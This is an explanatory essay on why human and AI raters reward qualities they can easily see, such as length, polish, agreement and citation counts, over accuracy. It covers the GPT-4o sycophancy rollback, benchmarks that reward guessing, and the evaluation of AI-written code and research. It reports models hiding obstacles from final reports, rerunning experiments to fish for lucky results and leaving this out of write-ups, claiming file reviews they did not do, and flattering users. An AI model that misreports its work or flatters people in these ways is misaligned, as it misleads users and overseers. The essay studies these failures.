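With only 200 equal-length contests, 48% is too close to 50% to establish that Y is better. The adjustment also assumes that the questions were similar in both groups. If X writes at length mainly on hard questions, and is better at those, some of the 0.59 reflects skill. If X's extra text included a true warning about kidneys, users were right to prefer it, and the adjustment removes credit X deserved. An adjusted ranking estimates which model people would choose at equal length, which may not be the model that gives better answers.

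Tianle Li and others introduced this kind of style control on Chatbot Arena in 2024, with terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

### Early results on length and agreement

Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that longer answers accounted for much of the reward that models gained in training. Training models with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. The reward models they studied are now several generations old.

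That same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues ran a regression on preference data released by Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

The weight on agreement has at least two possible explanations. Some users may enjoy hearing that they are right. But a user who wants only the truth could also reward agreement, because to someone who believes that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, an answer that agrees looks more accurate. The regression gives the same weight in both cases. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving users the correct answer after the vote and asking if they want to change their vote. Users who wanted the truth should switch if they had voted for the wrong answer.

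Researchers can also regress a reward model's scores on the same attributes to find out what it learned from people's choices. SEAL, a paper presented in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems* (2024), did this with open-source reward models and Anthropic's data. Scores rose with the features developers wanted but were also notably sensitive to unwanted ones. In parts of the data where AI labellers disagreed with the human choice, the reward models failed to match that choice 26% of the time. SEAL often traced such failures to ambiguous entries. Ambiguity differs from low evaluability because if two answers are about equally good, more knowledge won't help a rater find a clear winner.

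### Citations that don't support the claim

Chatbots that search the web add links to their answers. A user can see at a glance how many links an answer has, but has to open and read a page to learn whether it supports the claim. This evaluability gap should lead people to reward answers for the number of links.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Search Arena* with 12,652 votes they collected between March and May 2025. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web access, and could vote for the answer they preferred. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the pages cited for each claim, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

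| Difference between the answers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Longer, all questions | 0.334 |
| Longer, factual lookups only | 0.156 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| More claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 |
| More claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 |
| More claims that the cited page contradicts | No clear effect |

Each weight is the change in the log-odds of winning for a one-unit change in a normalised difference. With a weight of 0.334 on length, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise evenly matched rival would win 58% of the time.

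Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in user preference as relevant ones. Low evaluability explains this well, since a user who doesn't open the links can't tell the two apart. But an answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of both kinds, and users may have liked the extra claims. Some of the irrelevant citations also linked to a page on a related subject, or supported a claim that inferred slightly more than the page said. A user who opened the link might have accepted some of those. The result for contradictions is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were.

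The study also contains evidence that people reward more than the presence of links. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary Chatbot Arena, with inline citations turned off. Overall, the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, users preferred the search version (p = 0.012). The paper's p-values appear to be one-tailed, because two of the others match its vote counts only if the tests were one-tailed. The usual two-tailed value here would be about 0.024. Users were responding to something in the text, perhaps the precise dates and figures that searching provides. But precise figures look accurate even when they are wrong, so this doesn't show that users detected accuracy.

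Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally did better than comparable models without reasoning even though they tended to cite fewer sources, so citation counts didn't decide the contests.

The weight on length was less than half as large for factual lookups, where extra text usually adds little, as for all questions together. Users seem to want detail where it is useful, since a fixed preference for long answers would have given similar weights for every type of question. But the smaller weight could also mean that users spot padding more easily in answers to simple questions.

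Users' preferences among source types are also hard to interpret. Answers that cited social media got slightly more support (0.057), and answers that cited Wikipedia got slightly less (−0.071). Users may have had good reason to reject the Wikipedia answers. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question, or unsuitable for questions that needed current information. In one comparison about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

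The paper stresses that all of these results are correlations. A stronger test would show different users the same answer, with the same number of links, and vary only whether the linked pages support the claims. If approval didn't change, but users who had to open the links did distinguish between the two versions, an evaluability gap would be the best explanation.

### The style that post-training produces

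Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. It includes training on preferences, so its effect on writing style could reflect what raters find easy to judge. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* measured this effect by having base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings from human texts. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so that length couldn't explain differences in style.

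Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. In all five genres tested, the post-trained models' continuations also had less word-for-word overlap with a large collection of public text from before 2023 than the base models' did.

Part of this style corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity. To find it, the researchers averaged each post-trained model's activity over 25 examples, did the same for its base model, and took the difference. When they removed this direction as the model wrote, Pangram's detection rate dropped by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of the 11 models. For two others, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-RLVR, it dropped by less than 6 points. The researchers suggest the effect depends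 on the model family and the method of post-training.

Post-training changes style a great deal, but these results don't show that raters caused the change. Developers usually start post-training by having the model imitate example answers from people or other models, which could teach the style before any rater makes a choice. Readers can see polish, so an evaluability gap would have to favor it indirectly. Raters might choose polished answers because they can't tell which answer is sounder, or they might simply like polish. Applying the detectors to the same model after the imitation stage, and again after preference training, would show how much each stage contributes, but not why raters chose as they did.

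### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

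Several changes to a reward can together favour flattery even if none does so alone. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 points higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.25 points towards flattery. The honest reply still scores 0.35 points higher after any one change, but the flattering reply scores 0.15 points higher after all three. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this reversal.

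Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have affected the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

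OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between favourable test results and concerns it had no measure for. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described this as the wrong call.

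The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave spot checks more weight, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

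Evaluability explains part of this. If a chatbot calls a user's business plan excellent, the user can't tell from that reply whether it would praise any plan. That depends on conversations the user never sees, so the value is absent from the output in the sense used earlier. The expert testers work with each new model, so they had something to compare this one with, and they were the ones who became uneasy. A user who follows bad encouragement also discovers the harm long after pressing thumbs-up.

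But much of the flattery can't have been hard to see, since the problem was plain within three days of the rollout. Many users may have recognised the praise for what it was and enjoyed it. The most direct explanation is that OpenAI added a measure of momentary approval and had no launch test for the behaviour this measure was likely to encourage. A tester could have presented the same plan once as their own and once as a competitor's, and compared the verdicts. The evaluability gap mainly helps to explain why the user ratings didn't reveal the problem.

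Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives figures. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Users now give models whole tasks and may read only the final report. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models for this kind of work, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. They took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, called "Blocker Deception".

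Outside testers reported related faults. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test for coding agents because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that, despite impressive benchmark results, early testers complained that the models ended tasks too soon and gave confusing responses. OpenAI believed that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

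Failing to mention an obstacle is similar to suppressing error messages in the CUDA example, because a grader who sees only the final report will probably prefer one that doesn't mention the missing file. If OpenAI's graders worked this way, training would have encouraged such omissions, but nothing OpenAI has published establishes that they did.

Pressure to be brief could have the same effect. OpenAI promotes both models as producing better results with fewer output tokens, and a model that learns to write less may drop awkward details along with other details. Sol's omissions in the coding test fit this explanation better than concealment, because hiding an ordinary fact about a program would serve no purpose.

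The grading criteria may also have been wrong. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. Mowshowitz formed this impression from use and had no access to the training signal.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can therefore report many of these obstacles when told to, so the problem is at least partly their default behavior. To find the cause, OpenAI could show graders pairs of reports that differ only in a sentence admitting the obstacle, and give the full record of the work to only some of the graders. If only the graders without the record preferred the report without that sentence, the cause would be an evaluability gap. If both groups preferred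 it, better access to the record would not help, and OpenAI would need to change the grading criteria.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many subjects and lets them decline to answer. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The figures below come from the November report and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

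| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for guessing in a 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.5, the deduction is one point, and a guess with a 25% chance of being right loses half a point on average.

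In the Artificial Analysis results, the choice of scoring rule determines which of two models leads. The overall scores fit a rule that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and, with a hallucination rate of 11%, about 5% wrong, and it scored 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which under the same rule implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong and declined about 17%. Carbon therefore leads by 6 points, but Opus would lead by about 7 if only right answers counted.

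Such benchmarks reward guessing because their scoring rule doesn't penalize wrong guesses. This isn't an evaluability gap, since the grader has the answer key and can tell that a guess is wrong. A developer who selects models by these scores has chosen a bad metric, and better-informed graders would not fix it.

Human ratings could encourage guessing by a different route, one where evaluability would matter. A rater who can't check a fact sees a wrong answer as an answer, but sees "I don't know" as close to a refusal. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, refusal lowered overall scores more than any other error. Both routes lead to more guessing, so a high hallucination rate isn't enough to tell which one produced it, and Artificial Analysis does not report how the companies trained these models.

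The range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models guess. Raters everywhere find facts hard to check, so that difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why Google's two models guess so much less than the others. The drawback of guessing less is that more questions go unanswered. Argon declined to answer about half of all the questions. Carbon's accuracy was 10 points higher than Argon's, perhaps partly because it was more willing to try. A person who wants the model's best guess would find Argon frustrating, and would be better served by an answer with an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

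## Early judgements compared with later results

Users gave GPT-4o's advice a thumbs-up before they could find out whether it was good. Researchers can sometimes check early judgements like these by recording them when the work is new and comparing them with a better measure of quality that becomes available later. This method can test judgements against values that were hidden from the judge or did not yet exist.

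Different errors in early judgements affect training differently. A judge who overrates every research proposal by two points will approve too many but still rank them correctly. This error doesn't affect training with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the differences between scores. If a judge's scores have no relation to later quality, the AI learns nothing useful from them. A judge who overrates one kind of work more than another does more harm, because training will favour the overrated kind.

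### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, applied this method to ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored written proposals, some by human researchers and some by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher received a random idea from topics they had chosen, without knowing whether a person or the AI had proposed it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, reviewed the papers and the code.

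The table shows average scores from 1 to 10 for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower afterwards. With so few ideas, the final gaps could be chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further on every measure. The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 against 113). Poor execution probably doesn't explain the larger drop, though, because reviewers gave the two groups the same marks for code quality and nearly the same for keeping to the original plan.

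Early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between early and late overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Both estimates are rough, and either is consistent with a true correlation of 0.3.

Reviewers of the proposals had no results to judge, and they often assumed that the results would be good. One thought an AI idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Even a careful reader could not have learned from a proposal whether the idea worked. But some of the faults that reviewers found later were already visible in the proposals, such as heavy computing requirements or a missing comparison with established methods. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Reviewers had hardly mentioned missing comparisons or computing requirements before the work was done.

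The AI was also worse at judging what was feasible in a three-month project. Six of its ideas called for people to assess the results, and a reviewer had praised one of them for its planned study with native speakers. To save time and money, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of human assessment for all six. Leaving these ideas out did not change the main result.

Training on human approval could produce proposals that look better than they turn out to be. But Si and colleagues didn't compare models with different training, so the cause is unknown. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and other kinds of research might give different results. The later scores are also opinions, although the reviewers who gave them had seen the experiments.

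### Code that passes its tests

For code, the quick judgement often comes from automatic tests and the slower one from people who know what a project needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could add to its code without more work.

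Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults, such as being hard to read or maintain. One didn't perform its main function correctly. METR estimated that fixing an attempt that had passed would take 26 minutes on average. Except for errors in the main function, these faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, which suggests that the test results were a poor guide to them.

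Four attempts are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if projects would accept nearly half of such code, all four attempts would be unacceptable about one time in 14. The people who judged the code also didn't work on the projects.

METR (2026) addressed both problems by asking four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for three projects. The patches came from five models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problems that users had reported in open-source software, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

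METR counted that 68% as 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, models scored on average 24 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the reported problem, and The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed how many rejections were for functional errors. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that developers often write them to check one particular change, so a different solution that works can fail. That seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Only one of the 27 issues checked had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

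The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more recent test on other kinds of office work, in which none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

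A quality that tests don't measure can still improve. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the progress maintainers saw was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Anthropic may have rewarded readable code by some means other than tests, or readability may have improved along with general skill.

Neither comparison covered how the code later performed in use. A maintainer's prediction that a patch will be hard to change next year is also an early judgement.

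### Research projects by AI agents

Readers of a research paper see even less of the work behind it than maintainers see of the work behind a patch. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore chose judges who already knew the problem well. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

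Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought its first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agent also ran hundreds of experiments without help. But it tested the hypotheses on small sets of invented or hand-picked data, gave up on them too early, and drew broad negative conclusions. As with the proposals that Si and colleagues studied, someone who had judged only the plan would have expected a better result.

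The agent also had AI reviewers. One, which saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, never recommended acceptance. It listed many of the faults that the original authors later named, but among minor complaints, and it usually gave a "weak reject", a milder verdict than theirs. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of redesigning the research. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested this tool separately and concluded that it can't be trusted on its own.

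The original authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues released their reviews and logs so others could check the verdicts. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found most of the same faults.

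*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods at equal running times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's gain. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

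The models' own reports gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If such runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell how many runs produced it. During the work, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. Both models also explained their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

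Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agent had hidden or misrepresented results. It dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. The findings may differ because Epoch set a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper and told the main agent to check its helpers' work. That instruction led the agent to catch five false or invented results. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour fits this explanation, since it searched for lucky runs in Epoch's test but reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues repeated a project with it. But the two studies differed in many other ways, so the explanation is only a guess.

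Final reports can mislead about routine work too. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review files, then compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user, so roughly half of all runs ended with an incomplete review that the user wasn't told about. Agents that overclaimed were almost twice as likely to miss planted defects as agents that had opened every file.

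According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, a team that assessed 135 AI-written papers found integrity defects in 114 of them. None of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. Checkers do better when they can see more than the finished paper. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents reviewed one another's studies, and reports that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Running code can reveal a wrong number, but not whether the experiment was worth doing.

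### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty when proofs are written in a formal language. A proof checker can then determine whether a proof is correct without waiting for later results, no matter how long the proof is or how persuasive the surrounding text is. Training against the checker can't reward a convincing mistake in the proof. Proofs in ordinary prose lack this protection, and language models have written convincing ones that were false.

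A correct theorem may still be unimportant, and its author may not understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

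A video gives reviewers information that a proof checker can't, but fluent speech misled the students in the Dr. Fox studies, so questions from an expert would be a stricter test. With formal proof, reviewers no longer have to judge correctness, but they still have to judge other hard attributes, such as importance. The disagreements between the NeurIPS committees suggest that people don't judge importance very consistently either.

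### Can people evaluate alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI agents, which would be safe only if someone could tell good alignment research from bad. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, is optimistic about this because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one.

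The studies above support Leike up to a point. Reviewers for Si and colleagues took 53 minutes on average to assess a project that had taken 103 hours. But they did so after someone had run the experiments, and the scores experts gave before the experiments hardly predicted the outcome. The authors who graded the agent's papers for Kirgis and colleagues had already spent months on the same questions. In both cases, evaluation was quick because somebody had already done time-consuming work.

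Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, because the AI reviewers kept rejecting two papers that the agent couldn't improve. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally skilled.

Leike's critics reply that evaluation can be easier than production and still not be good enough, because overseers would have to reject nearly all the bad proposals. If one proposal in 100 is sound, and overseers accept 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, only about 8% of the proposals they accept will be sound. To raise that to 90%, they would have to cut their false positive rate from 10% to 0.1%. If half of all proposals were sound, a false positive rate of 10% would be low enough to reach 90%. The argument is strongest when good proposals are rare, or when training has made the bad ones convincing.

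In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted 48% of wrong programs after training. At that rate, only 2% of the accepted proposals in the example would be sound. Those raters were students with ten minutes per program, so alignment experts with weeks should do much better. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the original authors rejected both of the agent's papers. These results show that experts can be strict, but they don't show how many bad patches or papers experts would accept, because nobody had a more reliable measure to check their verdicts against.

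Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which depends on arguments that no experiment or proof can settle directly. For example, an experiment can test whether a training method reduces false statements on a benchmark, but it is largely a conceptual question whether honesty on that benchmark is a reason to trust a much more capable model. Carlsmith expects empirical work to be easier to evaluate.

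*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) fits this distinction. Its automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automatic auditing tools can measure. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the new methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

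But the agents in the two studies of research projects did empirical work, and evaluating it still took careful judgement. Epoch could measure how well a method performed, but had to read the models' records to discover that they had repeated runs in search of a lucky result. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the experiments ran correctly, and the main faults were in the choice of data and the agent's conclusions from it. Empirical projects therefore share much of what makes conceptual research hard to evaluate.

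Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even AI agents with no wish to deceive could produce a misleading case for safety. They worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. They also share a worry raised in the earlier dialogue on biased ratings, that the mistakes left after training on human approval are mostly ones people miss.

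Combining many studies may not help. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose the odds start even, and each paper doubles the odds that the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one theory of how models behave. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is, the chance of scheming is about 10%, a hundred times higher. Treating the papers as independent would then make the conclusion far too confident, even if every paper were done carefully.

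This is the same shared blind spot as in the earlier rating examples, but in research instead of rating. AI agents may share training data, methods and even internal parameters, and their human reviewers may share assumptions. The agent studies offer some support for this. Kirgis and colleagues found that models from different companies committed to weak approaches in the same way, and Epoch found that they inflated their results in the same way. But people caught those errors, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are worried about errors that people miss, which can't be counted in any comparison until a better measure exists.

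In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake in time, because it might come to light only when a model already in use does harm. They suggest practising on questions that have known answers. An agent could tackle a research problem that people solved after its training data ends, or non-experts could judge work that experts can check. Researchers would then learn how often convincing answers are wrong before they had to rely on one that nobody could check.

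## Trials of ways to make hard qualities judgeable

Several teams have tried to help judges assess qualities they would otherwise miss. They mostly used questions with known answers, so that they could count how often the help led to a correct verdict. The kind of help depends on why a quality is hard to judge. Judges need reference information if they don't know how to interpret a value, an easier way to check if the quality is hidden in the output, and something besides the output if the quality doesn't show there at all.

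### Expert standards

In the CD changer study, one sentence about the normal range was enough to make a hard quality judgeable. Few qualities of text have a range that can be described in one sentence, so developers give judges worked examples, scales with a description of each point, or criteria from experts.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) developed written standards for judging the sources that chatbots cite when they answer questions about the news. They based the standards on the reasons senior experts gave in interviews for their verdicts on real AI answers. A judge uses the standards to sort each source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and to mark whether a state controls the outlet. A formula converts the results into a score from 0 to 100. Where the people applying the standards kept disagreeing,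 the team rewrote the definition or changed the scale. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then agreed at 0.83 on source type and 0.69 on state control (0 is chance).

The team built an AI judge to apply the standards and compared it with two judges that AI coding agents had designed from a short description of the task.

| Agreement with the experts | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code, unguided | Codex, unguided |
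|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of single sources | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detection of bad sources | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score | 12.8 points | 28.9 points | 27.6 points |

The expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code, so a better model doesn't explain its lead over the first unguided judge. But the team had refined it repeatedly against experts' labels, while the unguided judges had no labels and only one round of revision. Testing a judge with the labels but not the standards would show which of the two accounted for the lead. The experts also counted any commercial page as a bad source, and an unguided judge lost marks if it used a different definition.

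A correlation of 0.37 means the best judge put two answers in the experts' order only about 63% of the time. Agreement is probably this low because an answer's score is an average over its citations. Most answers mix good and bad sources and have similar averages, so small errors can reorder them.

The standards also cover the type of outlet, which is fairly visible. A judge can recognise a state broadcaster without opening the link, but the type of outlet doesn't show whether the page supports the claim, which is what users in Search Arena seemed to miss. Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that developed the method, have not yet validated a judge for factual accuracy. That judge would have to extract and check each claim, and knowing the scale doesn't make the checking take less work.

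### Critiques

An AI critique can make checking easier by showing the rater where to look. For example, if the critique is that answer A never mentions the kidneys, the rater can look up that one claim instead of searching for whatever might be wrong.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that critiques from a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the idea to code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues report in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The summary critic and CriticGPT both sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

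Newer AI critics still make errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time, and three AI reviewers' points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the AI reviewers' points were more significant. Readers therefore get better leads from the AI if they check every point, but absorb more errors if they check none.

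Presentation can help too. In a short timed task in *ExCritique* (2026), people found more faulty AI explanations with an interactive visual display than with a simpler tool.

A judge may be unable to use a critique even if it is good. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critiques help AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, both gave their arguments, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

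| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |

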